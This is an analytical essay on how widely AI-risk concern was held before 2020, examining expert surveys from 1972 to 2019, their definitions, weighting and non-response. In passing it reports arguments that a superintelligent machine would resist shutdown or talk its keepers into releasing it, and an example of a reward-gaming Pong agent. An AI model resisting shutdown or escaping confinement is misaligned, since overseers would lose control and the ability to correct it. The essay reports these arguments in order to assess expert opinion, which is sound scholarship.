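# Expert and financial opinion about the risks of advanced AI before 2020

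## Concern about advanced AI before 2020 and the ways of measuring it

Concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people will build machines more capable than themselves and be unable to control them. A few mathematicians and computer scientists had voiced this worry since the 1950s. By the end of 2019, an outsider could also try to estimate how widely others shared it from surveys, a research literature, betting questions, market prices and donations. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these sources is that they do not all measure the same belief.

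### What the worry was

Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger lies in deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. An optimiser is any system that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Their argument does not require the machine to hate people.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at Berkeley, described how a system can cause harm by pursuing an incomplete objective. If an outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, the system will often push the other variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas,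 who got exactly what he asked for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a more everyday example, in which a cleaning robot whose designer never thought to mention vases knocks one over because it can clean faster that way.

If a cleaning robot breaks something, someone can switch it off. The worry about advanced AI is that this remedy fails as capability grows. In October 2019, Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a superintelligent machine would foresee being switched off and act to prevent it, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, held that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built one in. Russell replied that self-preservation arises anyway, as a subgoal of almost any objective. His reply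 assumes that the machine pursues a fixed objective and plans far enough ahead to notice threats to it. Russell thought the field was building towards such machines, and much of the disagreement is about whether he was right.

### From Good's paper to the large laboratories

Concern about advanced AI is nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The usual starting point, though, is a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. He wrote it in 1965, but some citations give 1966, the year it was formally published according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

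*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He mentioned the danger only as a condition, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

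Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He did not believe that laws could prevent superhuman intelligence, because each advance brought too great an economic and military advantage. He also did not believe that anyone could safely confine it, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

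The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki. Its stated mission was at first to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later to reduce the risk of an unfriendly one. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was founded in 2005. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, which gave the fullest statement of the case for concern. One of the book's central claims, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine does not acquire decent aims merely by becoming more intelligent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks found this incoherent, arguing that a program smart enough to subvert human society would surely understand that it was causing people problems. Russell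 replied that it might well understand this, but that its objective would still give those problems no weight.

Between 2015 and 2017 the large laboratories took up safety work, which they described in more cautious terms. OpenAI (2015), which began as a non-profit laboratory, said in its founding announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems. They deliberately left out superintelligence because they considered extreme scenarios unnecessary and likely to invite imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*,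 and described its problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

A year later Google's sister company DeepMind said that it had a team dedicated to technical AI safety. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described that team's work with OpenAI on machines that learn a goal from people instead of from a written formula. In a repeating loop, an agent acts, a person picks the better of two clips, each a second or two long, a second program learns from these choices to predict what people will approve, and the agent tries to maximise the predicted approval. About 900 such judgements taught a simulated figure to do a backflip. When the researchers stopped the human feedback early, however, the second program had to guess about unfamiliar situations. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong then hit the ball back and forth for ever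 instead of trying to win the point, a harmless example of the failure that Russell had described.

Because of this change of vocabulary, the number of safety papers or the size of safety budgets may not reflect concern about human extinction. A researcher could work full-time on reward errors in Pong and still think it silly to discuss extinction.

By 2016 experts were also arguing about the survey results. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article with his own survey. Dafoe and Russell objected to the survey's design and to his interpretation of it, and found its results similar to those of an earlier poll that Bostrom had helped to run. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Etzioni replied constructively and apologised.

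### Timeline, risk and priority

The question "Are experts worried about AI?" combines three questions: when a very capable machine will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is if it does, and whether anyone should be working on the problem now. A person can hold almost any combination of answers to them.

A timeline is a belief about when advanced AI will arrive, so it requires a definition of advanced AI. The surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined it for a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013, because they expected phrases like "human-level intelligence" or "singularity" to put some respondents off or make the questionnaire seem tied to a particular camp. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and later conceded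 that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 using a stricter definition, under which unaided machines must "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues point out that the looser definition should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. A difference between the two surveys' results therefore does not necessarily mean that experts changed their minds.

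A timeline is strictly a set of probabilities, but most summaries report the year by which a respondent gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance. They then combine these years using either the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, or the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of answers. If five people answered 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median would be 2040 and the mean would be 2133, which is far from every answer. Müller and Bostrom's real data are skewed in the same way, with a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Respondents could enter any year from 2012 to 5000, so the extreme answers were all late ones, which raised the mean. Both figures exclude people who ticked "never".

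Beliefs about risk concern how dangerous HLMI would be. The worst outcome is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Both surveys offered five possible long-run outcomes, the worst of them "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom described this as existential catastrophe and Grace and colleagues as "e.g., human extinction", which is not quite the same. Müller and Bostrom also reported mean probabilities, while Grace and colleagues reported medians, so the headline figures are not directly comparable.

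Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" before they answered the question about outcomes. That makes the answer a conditional probability: the chance of one thing given that another has happened. To get the overall chance of a catastrophe from HLMI, one has to multiply:

$$P(\text{catastrophe from HLMI}) = P(\text{HLMI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{HLMI})$$

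Someone who gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, believes the overall risk is 5 per cent. Someone who is sure that HLMI is impossible can answer 40 per cent to the same conditional question and still believe the overall risk is zero. The conditional answer also covers no set period, so converting it to a risk for this century requires the same person's estimate of when HLMI will arrive.

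Whether to work on the problem now is a judgement of priority, which can differ even when timelines and estimates of the danger are the same. A researcher who expects HLMI in 100 years can leave safety to her successors if she thinks it will take 30 years of work, but if she thinks it might take 120, the work is already late. Russell made this point against Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it.

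The asteroid comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is. The asteroid's path is known and engineers could start designing against it immediately, whereas in 2019 nobody knew what kind of system HLMI would be. A sceptic can accept both the danger and the long lead time and still argue that research on existing systems will not carry over. Amodei and colleagues were in effect betting that it would, since they chose problems they expected to become more important as systems improved.

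Some people held one of the three beliefs without holding the others. Good had a short timeline and wanted the machine built sooner. Vinge also had a short timeline, but he feared the result and doubted that anyone could prevent it. In the 2016 survey, about 70 per cent of respondents called the problem Russell described at least moderately important, but 63 per cent rated work on it at that time as less valuable than work on other problems in the field.

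### Five kinds of evidence, and what an error costs

Evidence from before 2020 about beliefs on the risks of advanced AI comes in five kinds. They differ in whose beliefs they record and what those people lose if they are wrong.

- Surveys record the opinions of the researchers who chose to answer, and a wrong answer costs them nothing; Grace and colleagues kept replies confidential and paid people for completing the questionnaire, not for accuracy.
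- Academic publications and collective statements record what authors and signatories are willing to defend under their own names, and a mistake costs them some reputation, usually slowly.
- Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where they compete for points, record the beliefs of whoever takes part, and those people lose money or standing when a question resolves against them.
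- Share prices and interest rates record the beliefs of investors in proportion to the money behind them, which is also what they stand to lose, while company disclosures and official risk rankings record what managers and officials thought worth putting in writing, at the price of legal trouble or embarrassment if they left out something that mattered.
- Spending on AI safety research, meaning research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI systems and not at making them more capable, records the priorities of donors and employers, who give up whatever else the money would have bought.

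Surveys and statements record what people say they believe, while trades, investments and grants reflect beliefs that people have put money behind. The second kind of evidence is more trustworthy in one respect, because people who commit money have a reason to think first.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Counting pledges would therefore give a much larger figure than counting spending. Neither figure would measure only concern about risk, because OpenAI's stated goal was to advance AI for everyone's benefit.

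Spending also reflects all three beliefs at once. The size of a grant depends on when the donor expects advanced AI, how great they think the risk is, whether there is useful work to fund, and how much they have to give, and no one can recover these separately from the amount. A rich donor who thinks catastrophe is likely but research is hopeless will spend nothing, and will be indistinguishable in the accounts from one who has never heard of the problem. A survey can measure opinion about the risk alone, although respondents stake no money on their answers. Bets on human extinction have a further problem, because the winner could not collect.

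## Small expert polls, 1972 to 2013

Until 2016, only a handful of small polls had asked AI specialists about advanced AI. Most asked only about timelines. The few that also asked about harm or benefit each used a different question, and the largest of them collected 170 replies.

### The takeover question of 1972

The earliest known poll comes from Donald Michie, who ran machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

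These answers are hard to quantify because Michie did not publish how many of the 67 answered the question and attached no probabilities to the three words. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5 per cent might have called it substantial because of the stakes, while a colleague with the same estimate called it negligible. Still, close to half of those who answered did not dismiss the idea. Most respondents also thought that success in machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, which is compatible with seeing a real risk of losing control.

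It is also unclear what the respondents took "takeover" to mean. Elsewhere in the article, Michie describes computer networks that run a city's telephones, sewage, police and banking, and later become able to plan and decide. He warns that city dwellers would come to depend on systems nobody fully understands or controls. A respondent thinking of such networks could have ticked "substantial" without imagining anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

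The poll also asked when a computer would show intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 per cent for 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years, which adds up to only 62 per cent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, used a clearer table of the same results from Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. He gives 27 per cent for 20 years or less, 32 per cent for 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent for more than 50. Those percentages fit 16, 19 and 25 people out of 60, so the "19%" and "25%" in the reprint are almost certainly numbers of people. The reprint's figures for the shorter periods add up to 18 people instead of 16, which may come from reading values off the graph Michie printed.

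The correction makes the computer scientists of 1972 look more cautious, since about two-fifths of them, rather than a quarter, expected human-level machines to take more than 50 years. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median answer of 50 years was longer than the median in almost every later poll, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. So there was a good deal of worry about takeover in a field that mostly thought human-level machines were decades away. Michie did not publish the answers side by side, so it is unknown whether the people who worried were also the ones with short timelines.

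### What the researchers of 1972 proposed to do about it

Michie had already tried the questionnaire on a smaller group. In June 1972 ten men, most of them machine-intelligence researchers, met for five days at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* and found that Michie gave each participant two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He then sent the same questions to the 67. This largely settles whether Michie ran the poll himself, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish.

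The group's list of dangers included loss of control because people could not understand complex systems, "disregard of human values by autonomous urban control networks", help for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. The remedies they discussed included state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. Michie later recommended auditing procedures for software.

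They then agreed to do nothing yet, jointly concluding that computing would have increasingly important social consequences but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought it was too early to speculate and expected AI itself to help people foresee the consequences of different policies.

Powell considers the claim that it was too early disingenuous. Her main evidence is that Michie knew that James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was finishing a report for the British government that would steer funding away from work like Michie's. In April 1971 Michie had planned a meeting about threats, titled "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By the time it took place, the title no longer included "responsibility", and the record of the discussion gave benefits about as much room as risks. The timing fits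 Powell's explanation. The explanation fits McCarthy less well, since he could sincerely have believed that nobody can write rules for a machine whose design is unknown. Powell herself says that more research is needed on how funding and belief combined in each participant.

Michie asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study and tried to hold a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He could not find enough money or participants, and the one banker in the original group told him that the others had shown "rather little support". This response is better evidence of the group's priorities than the wording of its conclusion, since researchers could evidently regard the risk as substantial without wanting to spend more time on it.

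### Technologists and conference audiences, 2005 to 2011

The next known poll of experts on human-level AI came more than thirty years later. In 2005 William Bainbridge reported the views of 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", which covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He asked them when many possible inventions would arrive and how much good each would do. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, the median date for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085, and the panel scored their benefit to humanity at 5.6 out of 10.

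We cannot tell from this lukewarm score for benefit alone whether the respondents were indifferent or alarmed. If all 26 thought such machines would be mildly useful, the average might be 5.6. If 13 expected a triumph and answered 10 while the other 13 expected a disaster and answered 1, the average would be 5.5. Few of the 26 worked in AI. They came mostly from government laboratories, universities and companies, so we can learn something about technologists' views from the result, but very little about those of AI researchers.

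The Pew Research Center (2006) surveyed people about the future of technology and asked them to respond to a scenario in which autonomous technology becomes a problem. Those who rejected the scenario generally said that the humans who design technology would have no difficulty controlling it, although some feared the people who would control it. Those who accepted it pointed to growing complexity and declining oversight, much as the Serbelloni group had. The written answers show that the two sides disagreed about whether people can keep control of systems they no longer follow in detail.

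Other polls from these years were about timelines. Participants voted on dates at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, and Bruce Klein collected dates from a larger and less clearly defined group in 2007. Two later conference polls drew on people with a special interest in human-level AI. At the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers' term for work aimed directly at machines with broad abilities, 21 people filled in a paper questionnaire under their own names. Their 50 per cent date for a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation, was 2040. At the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford, 35 people, or 41 per cent of those asked, replied anonymously and gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

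AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) warns that such audiences are probably biased towards early dates. People who think a project will succeed soon are more likely to join it, and they then tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The same selection could affect answers about risk, but the direction is less obvious, because a conference on the impacts of general AI attracts both people who want to build it and people who are afraid of it.

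### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The poll that Müller and Bostrom ran between November 2012 and May 2013 shows this effect clearly, because they asked four groups the same questions. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI). Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of grand claims for the field. The second group consisted of participants at two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012. The third consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN), which admits only published researchers. The fourth, TOP100, consisted of the hundred most cited living authors in AI for whom Müller and Bostrom could find an e-mail address.

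For the outcome question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 per cent among the five possible long-run effects. The answers below are mean percentages for each group.

| Group | Replies / people asked | Response rate | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | On balance bad | Neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 / 88 | 49 | 18 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 17 |
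| AGI | 72 / 111 | 65 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 25 | 28 |
| EETN | 26 / 250 | 10 | 6 | 13 | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| TOP100 | 29 / 100 | 29 | 8 | 13 | 19 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 170 / 549 | 31 | 18 | 13 | 17 | 28 | 24 |

The groups gave similar mean probabilities to "on balance bad", from 12 to 17 per cent, but the AGI participants gave catastrophe four times as much probability as the Greek researchers did. Even so, the AGI participants were not at all gloomy overall. As enthusiasts for general AI, they seem to have expected it to have very large effects, good or bad. They put 52 per cent on the two extreme outcomes together, while the most cited authors put 28 per cent on them and thought a moderately good result most likely.

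Part of the gap may come from different beliefs about what happens after HLMI. When Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, the median answer was 90 per cent among AGI participants, 60 per cent in the philosophy group, 55 per cent among the Greek researchers and 50 per cent among the most cited researchers. A person who doubts that HLMI will lead to anything much stronger has less reason to expect a catastrophe from it. Such doubts could lower the estimates because the outcome question was about HLMI, although Müller and Bostrom print the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence".

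The assumption that HLMI will exist makes little difference to the risk implied by most respondents' answers. Only 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90 per cent likely. The other 142 gave a year, so they thought HLMI at least 90 per cent likely to arrive eventually, barring a major disruption to science. For each of them, the overall risk is at least nine-tenths of the risk they gave on the assumption that HLMI will exist.

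### How the 31 per cent depends on the weights

Müller and Bostrom report that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31 per cent, or about one in three. That figure is the sum of the 18 and 13 per cent in the bottom row of the table, and it depends heavily on who replied. The two conference groups were more worried than the others, and they made up 36 per cent of the people asked but 68 per cent of the replies.

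To see what difference this makes, one can recompute the average with other weights. If group *g* has weight $w_g$ and mean answer $p_g$, the pooled figure is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\sum_g w_g\, p_g}{\sum_g w_g}$$

For the two technical groups alone, with each weighted by its number of replies, the pooled figure for "extremely bad" is

$$\frac{26 \times 6 + 29 \times 8}{26 + 29} = \frac{388}{55} \approx 7\%$$

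Both groups gave "on balance bad" a mean of 13 per cent, so the total for the two bad outcomes is about 20 per cent.

| Who counts, and for how much | Extremely bad | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| All replies, as published | 18% | 31% |
| Each group counts equally | 14% | 28% |
| Each group counts by the number of people asked | 12% | 25% |
| PT-AI and AGI only, by replies | 22% | 36% |
| EETN and TOP100 only, by replies | 7% | 20% |

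(Recomputing the published "extremely bad" figure from the rounded group means gives 17 per cent, not 18. Skipped questions, together with rounding, could explain the difference.)

Which row to prefer depends on whose opinion one wants. Weighting by the number of people asked gives 250 Greek researchers more weight than the hundred most cited authors in the world, and it assumes that people who did not reply think like those in their group who did. For the view of people who build AI systems, 7 per cent is a better summary than 18, although it rests on only 55 replies. These technical researchers still gave a one-in-five chance that HLMI would be bad for humanity, with about a third of that on existential catastrophe.

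The 170 replies also come from fewer than 170 people. Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to each person who belonged to more than one group, but counted that person's answers in each group.

All these figures are means, which a few extreme answers can distort. If 27 of the 29 most cited authors had answered 1 per cent and the other two had answered 100 per cent, the mean would be 7.8 per cent, close to the published 8, even though almost everyone in the group thought catastrophe very unlikely. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* instead reports "renormalized median" responses for the outcome question, according to an online discussion guide, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. This presumably means that the book takes the middle answer for each of the five outcomes and scales the five to add up to 100. A median is a better guide to what a typical respondent believed, but a mean reflects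 the views of a very worried minority. Readers who want to know whether "the experts" expect disaster are probably thinking of the typical expert, whose view the 31 per cent does not describe.

### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom told the 100 most cited authors they invited that the poll would "only reflect the actual views of researchers if we get nearly everybody". Of those 100, 29 responded. Overall, 170 of the 549 people invited did.

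There was some reason to think that the people who didn't respond held different opinions, which would skew the results. Müller and Bostrom sent the questionnaire under their own names, and it mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book. Respondents from the two conference groups had attended events organised by one or both of them, while most people in the technical groups had probably never heard of them. The best-known refusal came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had published a famous critique of AI in 1972 and had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki. In a reply he allowed them to quote, he said that he saw no evidence that superintelligence was imminent and that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time".

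Not everyone who replied was sympathetic either. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, Stephen Muggleton, a machine-learning researcher, attributed the fear of AI largely to "sales of books and films". He added that humanity faces many long-term threats to its existence and needs all the intelligence it can engineer to deal with them. This objection has some force, because a question about how HLMI will turn out gives respondents no obvious way to account for the disasters that might happen without it.

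To test whether non-response had skewed their results, Müller and Bostrom drew a random sample of 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal e-mail to take part. Three did so. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the philosophy participant gave a date between that group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the concern that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

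The follow-up was much too small to show whether the authors who had not replied differed on timelines. If half of them had expected later dates than their colleagues, two picked at random would still both have come from the other half one time in four. The two were not a random pick either, since they answered under pressure when most of the sample still refused. More importantly, the comparison covered only timelines. Müller and Bostrom did not report what the three late respondents thought about the danger, so we cannot tell from the follow-up whether people who feared HLMI were more likely to answer.

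The 29 highly cited authors who replied, out of 100, gave "extremely bad" a mean probability of 8 per cent. The mean for all 100 would be 2.3 per cent if the other 71 would have answered zero, and about 17 per cent if they would have averaged 20 per cent. Both assumptions are fairly extreme, but nothing in the data rules out either figure.

Müller and Bostrom described the aim of their poll as gauging perceptions, not producing well-founded predictions. They also offered a more modest argument for studying the risk. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. That argument would still hold if the 31 per cent turned out to be 20 or 10, but it is their own argument and is not evidence of how many respondents would have accepted it.

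### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll addressed the same question by surveying fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whom the association elects for their contributions to the field. AI Impacts counted 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. This was clearly a better sample of senior researchers than the TOP100 group, which had 29 replies and a response rate of 29 per cent, and it included no conference attendees who might have skewed the total.

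The weakness of Etzioni's poll was its question. AI Impacts lists the poll among those about the timing of human-level AI, and an answer about timing doesn't show how dangerous the fellows thought such AI would be. Dafoe and Russell objected to the poll but found its results similar to Müller and Bostrom's, so the two sides were largely arguing about how to interpret similar data.

Etzioni had a good case against treating the pooled figures of 2012–13 as representative of the field. Two conference audiences supplied most of those replies, and the reweighting above shows that they account for much of the alarm. But his own poll asked about dates, so it could not show that leading researchers thought advanced AI was safe. Dafoe and Russell were right about that, and also right that people who expect long timelines can still be concerned.

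Their own position needed more support than this, however, because they had claimed in their title that "we" are worried. The only figures then available on how worried highly cited researchers were came from the 29 people in the TOP100 group, who on average gave existential catastrophe a probability of 8 per cent and a good or extremely good outcome 60 per cent. One can call that worried, since few people would board an aircraft with an 8 per cent chance of crashing. But the group was small and self-selected, and nobody had yet asked a large sample of working machine-learning researchers about the danger. Grace and colleagues did so in the same year.

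## Surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2019

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied. Selecting people by publication avoided the main weakness of Müller and Bostrom's poll, whose replies came mostly from two conference audiences. The respondents were mostly academics, and their median career length was only six years.

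The invitation did not mention the survey's topic. The survey took about 12 minutes, and each respondent received a random selection of the questions, so it could include more questions and test different wordings on different people. Almost all respondents seem to have received the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, since a later comparison of the 2016 and 2019 answers includes about 350 answers from 2016.

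### The median of 5 per cent

Respondents to the impact question divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, as in the earlier poll. The median answers were 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for "more or less neutral", 10 for "on balance bad" and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to 80, not 100, because each median was calculated separately. For the same reason, adding the last two doesn't show that the typical respondent gave a bad outcome 15 per cent.

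The "e.g." leaves room for other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, so a respondent who wrote 5 may have thought extinction itself much less likely than 5%. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) found it especially notable that scientists gave a project they knew well a one-in-twenty chance of ending about as badly as extinction, but she added that it could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". That doubt deserves some weight, because someone who thinks disaster unlikely but does not want to rule it out has to write some number, and 5 is a natural choice.

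The question came after a few about Good's "intelligence explosion", which might have made some respondents think of runaway machines. But half of those asked put the chance that the argument for an explosion is broadly correct at 40 per cent or less. The median probability that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions was 10 per cent within two years of HLMI and 50 per cent within thirty years. So the typical respondent probably did not have a sudden explosion in mind when answering 5 per cent.

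### Important, but not now

Later in the questionnaire, respondents read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reprints it. In the excerpt, Russell makes his points about incomplete objectives and self-preservation, and adds that a capable system will also try to acquire resources. The concern, he writes, is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. Respondents then answered three questions about the problem, with these results in per cent:

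| Question | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 11 (not a real problem) | 19 (not important) | 31 (moderately important) | 34 (important) | 5 (among the most important in the field) |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | 22 (much less) | 41 (less) | 28 (as valuable) | 7 (more) | 1.4 (much more) |
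| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 7 (much easier) | 19 (easier) | 42 (as hard) | 23 (harder) | 10 (much harder) |

Grace read these results as "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". The results support the premises, as 70 per cent called the problem at least moderately important, but they show less support for the conclusions. If the conclusion is that more researchers should work on the problem, the relevant figure is the 8 per cent who thought such work more valuable than other work in AI. The 28 per cent who thought it equally valuable would presumably be content to see it treated like any other topic.

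Nobody asked respondents for their reasons. They may have thought the problem important but premature, as John McCarthy did in 1972, or too hard to be worth the effort, since three-quarters considered it at least as hard as other problems in AI. The excerpt they were asked about never mentions extinction and describes the bad result only as possibly "highly undesirable". A researcher who had seen a program exploit a badly written objective could call the problem important on that basis alone.

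A more general question about AI safety research drew a more favourable response. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise such research relative to the present. According to their text, 48 per cent wanted it prioritised more and 12 per cent less, though the answers in their table add up to 47 and 11, presumably because of rounding. Their examples of safety research included work on long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified), and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. Respondents could therefore answer "more" if they cared only about interpretable algorithms, or if they simply thought the existing effort was tiny.

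Some respondents thought the public worry was mistaken. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 74 people described the misunderstandings they thought most important. According to AI Impacts, 11 of them named the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them, and 13 said that people underestimate how far away general AI is. Only two said that people underestimate systemic social risks. Because the question asked specifically about misunderstandings, these numbers do not show how common such views were among all 352 respondents.

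### The survey of late 2019

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a second survey, run mostly between 16 September and 13 October 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS), as well as the 352 respondents from 2016. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey, so they sent a corrected version, which respondents completed in March 2020. A few of the "2019" answers may therefore date from early 2020.

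In all, 373 people answered the question about the impact of HLMI.

| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2016 median | 2019 median | 2019 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 59% for the two good outcomes together |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 7% |

(The 59 per cent is what remains of 100 after subtracting the other three means.)

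The median for the worst outcome had fallen from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, but there are several reasons to doubt that researchers had become less worried.

One difference between the two groups is the definition they were given. New respondents in 2019 read about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that together perform more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 definition required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents could reasonably find the weaker machine less frightening. People who saw the stricter definition in 2019 did give slightly more pessimistic answers overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They were also the people recontacted from 2016 rather than a random half of the sample, so they may have differed in other ways.

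The recontacted group offers a better test, because it removes the difference in samples. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's answers from −2 for "extremely bad" to 2 for "extremely good". If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the probabilities that someone gave to the five outcomes, from best to worst, the score is

$$S = 2p_1 + p_2 - p_4 - 2p_5$$

Among the 68 people who answered the question in both years, the average score was almost unchanged (−0.006). The better-known figure of 49 matched people refers to those whose forecasts of dates could be compared. Among all respondents, the average score rose from about 0.52 in 2016 to 0.59 in 2019. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

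This test is weak at detecting changes at the bottom of the scale. If a person moves 3 percentage points of probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", the score rises by only 0.03. With 68 people, the average change was uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction, so a real fall in the probability of "extremely bad" from 5 per cent to 2 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The median can also exaggerate small changes. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median often jumps from one popular answer to the next. Suppose 101 people answer, of whom 50 write 2 per cent or less and 51 write 5 per cent or more, so that the median is 5 per cent. If just one person changes their answer from 5 to 2, the median falls to 2 per cent.

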